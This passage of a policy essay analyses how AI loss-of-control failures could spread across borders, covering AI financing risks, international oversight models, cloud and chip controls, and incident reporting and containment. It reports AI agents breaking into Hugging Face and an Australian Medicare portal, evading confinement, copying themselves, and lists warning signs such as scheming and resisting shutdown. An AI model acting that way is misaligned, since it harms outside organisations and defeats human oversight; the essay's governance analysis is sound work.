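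Much of this work concerns attacks that use AI rather than AI that has escaped control. Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote to G20 finance officials that frontier models could make cyberattacks faster and cheaper across the global financial system. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well firms keep services running. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once. Whether a criminal or a runaway AI agent is responsible makes little difference at first to a bank whose systems have stopped working.

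### The debt behind AI

An AI failure could also spread through finance without any bank's computers going wrong, because the companies that build data centres have borrowed enormous amounts, expecting to earn the money back from AI.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says it makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. In a circular arrangement, a chipmaker might invest in an AI developer, which signs a long contract to rent computing power from a cloud company. The cloud company then borrows against that contract to buy the chipmaker's chips. Each company's accounts look healthy because of the other two, and all three suffer if the developer loses its customers.

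The amounts are large even compared with government borrowing. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank expects the borrowing to grow in 2027 and spread to riskier parts of the credit market.

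The Bank of England estimates the total potential exposure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The figure includes the companies' existing debt and promises such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses.

A loss of control could set off a financial crisis this way if it led governments to order a leading developer to withdraw its models, or if it led customers to stop trusting them. The developer's income would fall, lenders would doubt that the data-centre loans would be repaid, and investors short of cash would sell whatever they could. An accident in a California laboratory might then raise the interest a farmer in Kenya pays on a loan.

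The incidents of 2026 fell far short of this. The Bank reports that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings have swung repeatedly, but that the effects on other markets have been limited so far and the British financial system has coped.

### Do the three conditions hold today?

The surge in borrowing for AI clearly resembles the surge in lending before Thailand's 1997 crisis. Among the largest companies, AI borrowing has more than doubled in a year and is still growing. But in the 1990s the money flowed from financial centres to emerging markets, whereas most of today's borrowers are American. In that respect, the current situation looks more like the years before 2008.

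The condition of a shared, heavily indebted lender is harder to judge, but it probably holds in part. The Bank of England describes high borrowing by hedge funds that follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. When some of these funds cut their borrowing in 2026, they helped push up French interest rates, though the effects on British bonds were small. The funds are a plausible link between markets, but their known positions are mainly in government debt. Opaque financing makes it difficult to find out how much AI debt is held by investors who would have to sell in a crisis.

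A fall in AI share prices would surprise few people who read the news. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports that Bailey had already warned that concentrated and intertwined AI investments could lead to a correction. Investors could still be unprepared, because a public warning doesn't mean that anyone has sold. Kaminsky and colleagues judged surprise by credit ratings and borrowing costs, which reflect what investors were prepared for. A serious loss of control would be more likely to catch investors unprepared, since OpenAI itself took ten days to notice that its agents had broken into other companies.

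AI comes closer than Argentina did in 2001 to meeting the conditions for fast financial contagion, but the contagion would probably start in the United States. A failure in a country with weak oversight would have to reach the financial network around AI, and few such countries have large AI companies, cloud suppliers or lenders whose troubles would worry investors in New York. If an AI agent wrecked the payment system of a small, poor state, the best financial comparison would be Ecuador in 1999, with serious effects at home and perhaps in a neighbour with close banking ties.

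Crises that spread outward from the financial centre are more of a worry than those that spread toward it. When investors at the centre need cash, they sell assets in countries that had nothing to do with the original problem.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When more people share a financial loss, each loses less. In the four-bank example, a loss of 12 becomes three losses of 4. But a faulty software update, like CrowdStrike's, delivers the same fault to every customer, however many there are. So the half of the four-bank result where more links make everyone safer has no direct equivalent for a worm or a flawed model.

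Panic is different too. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and holds 20 in cash and 80 in loans. The loans are sound, but the bank would get only 40 for them in a quick sale. If every depositor asks for their money back, the bank can pay out only 60, and the slowest get nothing. Depositors who expect others to run therefore have reason to run too, even if they believe the bank is sound, so fear alone is enough to make it fail.

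If 900 out of 1,000 firms stop using an AI model out of fear, it still works as well as before for the other 100. Fear can neither create nor remove a flaw in the software, which makes some software failures worse than bank runs. A central bank can stop a run on a sound bank by lending it cash, but lending can't repair corrupted records.

The nearest AI equivalent of a financial panic is a sudden loss of trust in a model that many firms share. Economists call something similar in finance a wake-up call. Ahnert and Bertsch, economists at the European and Swedish central banks, model two regions that might have the same weakness. Checking whether they do costs investors money, so they may not bother while all is well. A crisis in the first region gives them a reason to check the second. That crisis can make trouble in the second region more likely than if there had been no crisis in the first,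 even when investors learn that the second isn't exposed to the first's problem.

The same could happen with AI. If an agent deleted a hospital's records in Lima, hospitals in Madrid that used the same model would want to know whether theirs could do the same. Many would switch it off while they checked, and some would leave it off even if the cause turned out to be a mistake by someone in Lima. Only news of the failure would have crossed the border, as in the Singapore Consensus's argument about notorious incidents. The disruption would depend on how much the Madrid hospitals relied on the model and whether their staff still knew how to work without it.

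A rush away from one supplier could also overload the others. Suppose three cloud companies each handle 100 units of work and can handle up to 120. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each gets 50 more units but has room for only 20. With ten companies of the same size, the other nine would get about 11 more units each and could cope. Spare capacity absorbs shocks as capital does for banks, and one failure uses it up faster when there are fewer companies to share the load.

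Unlike a bank facing a run, which can't refuse withdrawals, a cloud company can refuse new customers and keep serving its existing ones. The firms that had just left the failed supplier would then have no replacement, and some might eventually be unable to make payments to others.

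## Is it better to raise standards everywhere or to protect the hubs?

Governments could try to improve AI oversight in every country, so that fewer failures start in weak states and fewer spread beyond them. Or they could protect the hubs, so that failures have trouble spreading no matter where they start.

Which works better depends on where the escaping failures come from and how many of them need a hub. In the earlier invented example, rich country A had 0.045 uncontained failures a year and weak country B had 0.1. An aid programme that halved B's figure would remove 0.05, about a third of the total. Guards at the hubs would act on both countries' failures. If a share *h* of those failures has to pass through a hub, and the guards stop a share *g* of what passes, they remove

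0.145 × h × g

failures a year. This equals the aid programme's 0.05 when h × g is about 0.34. Guards that stop half of what reaches them therefore do better than the aid if more than about 69% of failures pass through a hub. Guards that stop only a quarter can never do better.

With ten countries like B, halving the rate in one of them would remove less than 5% of the total, so the aid would have to work in all ten, while the guards would stay in the same few places. But this calculation counts only failures that escape to other countries. Better oversight in B might help its people when an agent wipes their hospital's records, but guards abroad would not.

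### Lists, audits and inspections

Banking, aviation and shipping already have systems for raising standards across countries without a world government. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses all three as models for AI governance.

| System | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Experts from other governments, through FATF | A public listing, which makes foreign banks warier |
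| Aviation | The UN's aviation agency and, separately, the United States | No new flights to the United States by the country's airlines |
| Shipping | Inspectors in the ports a ship visits | Detention of the ship until its owner repairs it |

FATF, the task force whose rules the shell-company experiment tested, usually sends about five experts to a country for ten working days. Its members agree on the final report at least 27 weeks later. Three times a year, FATF updates a grey list of countries that have promised to fix serious gaps and a black list of those that haven't cooperated. On 30 October 2026, it took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the black list.

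The grey list works through banks. Many update their risk software when FATF publishes the list and then scrutinise or refuse payments involving listed countries, although the list doesn't formally restrict any transactions. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, studied 86 countries, 45 of which had spent time on the grey list. Listing cut the money flowing into a country by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million a quarter for an economy that produces $100 billion a year. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and only 40–70% of it reversed after a country left the list.

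Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), also found a large fall, which Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose* gives as 7.6% of GDP. But older studies reviewed by Lagarda and Verastegui, one of 38 tax havens and another of 126 countries, found no consistent effect. Banks also consult many other lists and buy risk reports on individual customers, so they may learn little from FATF's label. Lagarda and Verastegui partly answer this objection by finding that inflows dropped by 1.2–1.4 percentage points when the label was published. Their data are quarterly, though, so something else in the same quarter could have contributed.

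Governments do change their laws under this pressure. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. But FATF's own review (2022), as reported in Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*, found that while 52% of countries had the necessary laws for identifying who really owns a company, only 9% met the standard for making them work.

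U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) is more favourable and credits the grey list with driving successful reforms. It is less clear whether the reforms reduce crime. Preliminary results in Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* show that terrorism was still increasing three years after a listing, but countries with growing terrorism may be the most likely to be listed.

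### Who pays when a regulator fails

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments rather than airlines, checking whether a state has the laws, the inspectors and the follow-through to keep its aviation safe. By January 2025 it had done this work in 187 countries, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* found that from 2022 to 2024 the average state had put about 69% of the requirements into effect, but only 63% of those on qualified technical staff and 57% of those on resolving safety problems. The audits began in 1999, so a quarter of a century of auditing has not been enough to ensure that states have the inspectors they need. Ten audits in the latest period were postponed because the states concerned asked for a delay.

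ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts airlines from countries whose regulators don't meet ICAO's minimum standards. It puts those countries in Category 2, as the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* explains. Their airlines can't start new services to the United States. Existing flights continue under closer surveillance, but American airlines have to stop selling seats on them as their own.

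Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes a speaker who credits the American programme with raising safety standards in more than 100 countries. He is one of the people behind the programme, and his claim doesn't show how many of those countries would have improved anyway. Still, the programme's threat is credible, and a government can see exactly what it has to fix.

The FAA judges the regulator, so a careful airline can suffer for its government's failings. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines could not add American routes, but American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. A poor country with a single international airline would find such a loss even harder to bear.

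Outside help can shorten the penalty. After an ICAO audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train people there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Trager and colleagues report that this help resolved a serious safety concern. This is only one success, and ICAO itself publicised it, but it shows the kind of help an audit can lead to.

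Port inspections penalize individual ships. The UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization, also audits governments, but it relies on ports to detain bad ships or turn them away. In 2008, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found that ships inspected by Sweden tended to have fewer faults at their next inspection. Some of that improvement may be chance, since a ship that does unusually badly once will often do better next time. The purge of Panama's registry suggests that pressure from ports can also affect the country whose flag a ship flies.

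This arrangement is easier on poor countries than the other two. The ports carry out checks that a small registry couldn't afford, and an honest owner can repair the ship and leave without waiting for the government to reform. But owners can send their worst ships to ports that rarely inspect.

All three systems use hubs to raise standards. Banks fear losing access to dollars, airlines want to land in American cities, and shipowners need European and Asian ports. A state that wants little from the hubs has little reason to comply. North Korea, for example, has stayed on FATF's black list for years.

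### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries that have adopted the agreed safety rules and can reliably enforce them. In the version they sketch, certification would require a country to license every model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

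Certified countries would then refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified country had gone into them. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to such countries. Under a stricter option, each country would have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Punishment would then follow by default unless a government acted to prevent it. Trager and colleagues think this could overcome the usual reluctance to punish a trading partner, but they admit the arrangement might break down if a big market left.

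Under the proposal, an international organisation would also help states that are willing but unable to oversee AI. It would monitor companies for any government that asked, and the government would impose the penalties. For a small state, this would cost less than building its own agency. The leading AI states would mostly inspect their own companies, because they wouldn't want an international body to learn their technical secrets.

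The import ban is weak here because it threatens countries that sell AI, and most of the states people worry about buy it. Software is also harder to stop at a border than a ship, and open-weight models are harder still. Refusing to export chips would affect more countries, but a state with very few chips has little of the AI that the refusal is meant to make safe.

Cutting a country off from foreign AI services could even increase its failures. Suppose that after a ban, half of country B's AI use stops and the other half switches to open-weight models that no developer monitors and that fail three times as often. B's failures would rise from 0.2 a year to 0.3. At that failure rate, the ban would reduce failures only if more than two-thirds of the use stopped. Lagarda and Verastegui similarly raise the possibility that the grey list moves some payments to informal transfers and digital currencies,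 which their data don't cover.

The United States is a harder problem. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI countries would probably soon license their own developers, but the United States has chosen voluntary commitments instead. All the best-documented failures of 2026 began in the United States or Britain, so an honest certifier might have had to refuse to certify one or both. If it had refused the United States, other countries would have had to stop importing American AI. Aviation avoids this problem because the country with the most valuable market imposes the penalties.

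### Help without a threat

Some countries would improve their oversight if somebody paid for it. The money could pay for shared testing, staff who understand AI models, and training for the people who respond when something goes wrong.

Little of this exists yet. The ten-member network of AI safety institutes is most useful to governments that already have an institute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion global fund for AI capacity in developing countries. Shared among 130 countries, that would be about $23 million each, enough to pay a small technical team for many years. The smallpox campaign struggled to raise this kind of money even though its benefit was more certain, so the AI fund may struggle too.

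Helping a country use AI is also different from helping it oversee AI. UN proposals put much of their emphasis on skills, data and computing power, which poor countries understandably want. If AI use grows faster than the ability to supervise it, failures will increase. A fund could reduce this risk by paying for a response team along with the servers.

Training response teams may be the cheapest way to start, because most countries already have a team for cyberattacks. Country B contains half of its 0.2 failures a year. If training raised that share to three-quarters, uncontained failures would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, the same result as halving B's failure rate. B's responders would need to know how to disconnect an agent, preserve the records and reach the company hosting it, but not how to inspect a frontier model.

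### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

One argument for protecting the hubs is that only a few companies rent out computing power on a large scale. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies should have duties like those of banks, which check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers tell them, and cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues mention that the companies could use these powers to switch off an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

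A cloud company can do part of this without reading its customers' data. It knows who pays the bill and how heavily the chips are used. From this it can probably learn to tell whether a customer is training a large model or just running one, and it can estimate how much computation the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't currently see what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

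The attack on Hugging Face would have got past many of these checks. OpenAI was running the agents for itself, so there was no outside customer to identify. The Modal customer whose application the agents used as a base was innocent, so checking that customer's identity would not have helped. Good records might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents had attacked it.

Heim and colleagues also concentrate on very large computing jobs, partly to spare ordinary customers from surveillance. An escaped agent on a single rented server would be far too small to stand out. If the threshold were low enough to catch it, the cloud company would have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses.

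Unless many countries adopt the proposal, AI work will move to providers with weaker customer checks, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. They based much of their case on US Executive Order 14110, which would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Controls on chips

A handful of companies make the best AI chips, and chips are easier to count than copies of software. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. It has aimed more to slow a rival than to prevent accidents, but the same controls could keep large numbers of chips out of places where nobody supervises them.

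In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips. The rule resembled the export half of Trager and colleagues' plan, except that a country's tier depended largely on its relations with Washington rather than on how well it oversaw AI. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

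Chip controls, like any shortage of computing power, do more to prevent large failures than small ones, and they don't affect chips a country already has. They also slow useful work. A university in Ghana that can't buy chips will have fewer people who understand AI, and those are the people Ghana's government would need to hire.

Trager and colleagues suggest a milder measure that would not stop anyone from buying chips. A registry would give each specialised chip an identity and record its owner, so governments would know where a large uncontrolled system could run, although smugglers would presumably not register their chips.

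### The White House Accord

Since the 2026 failures began at leading developers, the most direct way to protect a hub is to make those developers more careful. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an attempt to do this. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI. Six American companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards.

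The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that reviews by company boards are also due in January.

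The companies will hire auditors a month before anyone has agreed on the minimum standards for the controls. That may be harmless if the auditors spend January learning how each company works. It would matter more if a company chose an auditor first and then helped write standards that suited both.

An internal safety team with the authority to stop a test might have acted on the warnings OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside auditor who visits a few times a year would be less likely to catch such warnings, but could ask why the system that monitors agents' reasoning was not running.

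Audits could also create a new shared weakness, as the developers' reliance on Irregular did. If all six signatories use the same one or two auditing firms, a mistake in the auditors' methods could leave the same flaw undetected at every leading American developer. Using several firms and having each check some of the others' work would cost more but make this less likely.

No Chinese developer has signed the accord, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Even if the accord worked perfectly in California, it could still fail to cover many of the models that people in weak jurisdictions run on their own machines.

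### Depending on the guards

The government of Kenya or Peru can't check whether an American developer's auditor has done a good job. If it relies on protected hubs for its safety, it depends on decisions it has no say in. The United States revoked the executive order and dropped the chip rule within a few months of a new president taking office. Neither decision had much to do with whether Kenya or Peru was ready to manage without those policies.

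Security systems can also fail, as CrowdStrike's software did. A system that can disconnect dangerous AI agents at every large cloud company would need similar privileges, and a fault in it could disconnect thousands of harmless agents that hospitals and banks rely on. The cloud companies should test such a system on a few customers at a time, and each company should be able to override it.

Other countries already depend on the hubs, which weakens this argument against guarding them. A hospital in Lima that uses an American model on an American cloud depends on both companies whether or not anyone audits them. Better checks on the developer also protect against a flaw that would reach every country at once, which training Peruvian officials could not remove. Because of this dependence, Peru has reason to keep a way of working without the model and to ask to see the auditors' findings.

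For now, protecting the hubs should take priority for failures that need a frontier model or thousands of chips, since few weak states could get either without help from a hub. Local response teams make more sense against a neglected agent running a small model. The balance will shift towards local aid if small models keep improving. Suppose guards at the hubs stop half of the failures that reach them. If 80% of escaping failures pass through a hub, the guards stop 40% of the total, compared with about 34% for the aid programme in country B. If better small models cut the share passing through a hub to 40%, the guards stop only 20%, and the aid becomes the better choice. Training inspectors and engineers takes years, so governments would have to start paying for it well before the share fell that far.

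## How could states respond to a failure that began elsewhere?

Some failures will cross borders despite better oversight and well-guarded hubs. The affected government then has to notice the failure, find its cause, tell others, contain it and recover. Australia had to do much of this in 2026, after an OpenAI model got into four of its government systems, including a public statistics page for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on newspaper reports, gives the dates.

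| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model got in without a password | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack | About 60 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia told the national cyber agency | 89 |
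| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI has conceded that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. But Australia was responsible for the last 12 days of the delay, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays in Canberra. Australia is rich and has an AI safety institute, and a government with fewer staff might never have opened the email.

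### Noticing

Somani and colleagues find no shared criteria for recognising a loss of control. They also point out that detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that a model may behave differently once it is in use. A government that only uses foreign models therefore sees very little of the evidence.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, tried to supply the missing criteria. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and borrowed their method from the intelligence agencies that watched for signs of missile launches during the Cold War. They list seven warning signs in an AI system:

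- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own while appearing obedient
- manipulating vulnerable people
- deceiving its operators
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that it learned wrongly in training
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

They then define alarm levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the signs appear only in research, and at level 2 there are isolated cases in everyday use. Level 3 means repeated cases with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers measurable harm, or three or more signs in a single case. At level 5 the controls no longer work and the harm is widespread. The scale also marks a point beyond which people can't return a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

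Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published this scale in February 2026, and the break-ins that followed are hard to place on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which suggests level 1, but they also harmed an outside company and got around the measures meant to confine them, which suggests level 4. An official could have used the scale to justify either doing nothing or declaring an emergency. The scale would be clearer if it classified incidents by where the effects appeared rather than where the agent was running.

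They expect states with few resources to notice failures late, because AI systems there get less testing and fewer independent checks. In their example, a system that distributes humanitarian aid learns to maximise delivery speed and neglects people who are hard to reach. The speed figures look excellent, so the failure could continue for a long time.

Almost any government can afford some monitoring. Bollinger and colleagues rate three sources as highly feasible to use without legal powers: conversations with AI systems that users post online, public databases of AI incidents, and public code libraries. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has used posted conversations to document hundreds of real incidents. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of spotting a system that is copying itself across servers as low for outsiders but high for a regulator with access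 to companies' data.

Peru doesn't have that access to an American cloud company, nor does the United States to a Chinese one. Bollinger and colleagues therefore propose an international monitor independent of AI developers and of any one government. Philanthropists could fund it at first. When they wrote in June 2026, nobody had tested their methods on a confirmed loss of control.

### Finding the cause

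RAND has tested how officials might react to an attack before they know who or what is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

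In the first half, the advice depended on whom participants suspected. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

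A small calculation shows how sure officials would need to be. Suppose, with invented costs, that mobilising against China costs 10 if China is guilty and 100 if a rogue AI is, since mobilising might start a war and would rule out Chinese help. Cooperating with China costs 50 if China is guilty and 20 if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that China is guilty, mobilising is the better choice only if

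10p + 100(1 − p) < 50p + 20(1 − p),

which means *p* must be above two-thirds. An official who thought China 60% likely to be guilty should still cooperate. Under pressure, people may do the opposite. The participants said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give investigators more time.

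Smith and colleagues count only 17 current or former US officials among the 50 participants, and 11 of those were in one run. The rest were mostly analysts. No Chinese official was there to say whether Beijing would cooperate. The exercise is evidence of what a group of Americans would want, not of what would work. But the conflict between the responses doesn't depend on who took part.

Even the United States would struggle to identify the cause on its own. Participants pointed out that most people who understand AI models work for private companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. In the Hugging Face case, the explanation emerged only after two companies compared evidence. A state without its own analysts would have to rely on another government's account. It might reasonably hesitate to do so if the United States blamed China for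 an attack that an American model could have carried out.

### Telling others

Laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to notify a domestic regulator, while the rules for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks require governments to notify other governments, directly or through an international body.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
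| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Frontier developers to the state | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours |
| Nuclear accident convention (1986) | Governments to countries that may be affected, directly or through the UN's nuclear agency | A release of radiation that may cross a border and matter for safety there | At once |
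| International Health Regulations (2005) | Governments to the World Health Organization | An event that may become an international emergency | 24 hours after assessing it, with 48 hours for the assessment |

Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to disclose these break-ins, and that none of the break-ins so far has clearly met US states' definition of a reportable incident. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient, but it isn't clear whether EU rules required the company to report it. The EU's AI Act lists harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

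Under the health rules, by contrast, an outbreak can qualify without having done much harm. Officials ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade, and it qualifies if at least two answers are yes. The Medicare break-in did little known damage, but it was unusual and had already crossed a border, so it would have passed a similar test. Australia might then have heard in August, about three weeks earlier than it did, though the test would not have shortened the two months before OpenAI noticed.

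Governments wrote the convention on reporting nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly for two days, and the world learned of the accident after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. But a duty to report doesn't remove the temptation to keep quiet. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa. If a government announced that an AI had escaped at its leading AI company, the company might likewise lose foreign customers.

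*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, recommends a reporting window of about 72 hours and compares it to the rules for nuclear power and public health. It does match the health rules if a government uses all the time allowed for both stages. The right deadline depends on how fast the failure spreads. If each copy of a system makes another every 20 days on average, and nobody removes any, there will be about 1.2 copies after three days, 2 after 15 days, and 67 after the 84 days that Australia waited. In Palisade's tests, each copy took an hour at most. At that pace, the system could use up every machine it could reach before anyone filed a report.

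### When everyone already knows

In December 2025, Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people in them. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists what governments did next. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, and India demanded compliance reports. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, and the European Commission ordered it to preserve documents.

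xAI then blocked the images in places where they were illegal. People in those countries got some protection, while users elsewhere could keep making the pictures, including pictures of people who lived under stricter laws.

The commentary proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. That would have made little difference with Grok's images, which were public and drew reactions from the main governments within days. It could help more with an agent hiding on a server, since other governments could easily be unaware of it. In the Grok case, governments lacked a common demand that the company would have to meet everywhere. The commentary's other proposal, incident agreements between governments, comes closer to providing one. Each country would have a legal duty to respond, with at least a minimum response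 that all of them could manage.

### When only one government knows

A discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 raises the opposite problem. In a joint statement, they said that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

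This case shows how news of a shared danger can travel, although nobody lost control of an AI system. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to newer encryption standards. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use today, according to The Record. Most other governments presumably learned of the discovery from the news.

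There is a good case for this secrecy, because publishing the methods would help attackers everywhere. When word of the PHP flaws leaked early, website owners had to race against attackers. Withholding the methods also harms other countries less than it might seem, since the companies say the newer standards are unaffected, and any government can adopt those without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But an early warning would help most in countries with few engineers, which will take longer to switch and are among the least likely to be warned.

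The same compromise could work for an escaped agent. A government could tell others which servers the agent was using and which passwords it had stolen, without revealing the software flaw that allowed it to escape.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each side's announcement in almost identical wording, and neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

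Before the summit, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. A break-in at a statistics portal might not qualify. Lim and Kok also describe deep mistrust, including accusations of AI theft. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue in their title that the US and China need a habit of talking before a crisis.

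By early December neither government had publicly reported using the channel, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. It meets a need raised in RAND's exercise, where participants in every run wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI. It would be most useful in the first hours, when each side might suspect the other. Other countries would still have to hear from one of the two governments.

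### Containing it

A government can try to cut off an account, a machine or a network.

| What to cut off | Who can usually do it | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account | The AI developer or cloud company | An agent that depends on the account | Other accounts, stolen passwords and open-weight copies |
| A server or data centre | Its owner, or authorities in the country where it is | Every copy running there | Copies elsewhere |
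| A country's links to the internet | That country's government, through telecoms companies | Most traffic to and from abroad | Copies already inside |

The first option does the least damage to bystanders and the last does the most. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off nearly all the country's internet access during mass protests. It could do so quickly because a few companies provided most of the connections. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million. A similar order might keep out foreign copies of an AI system, but it would also cut hospitals off from cloud services they need.

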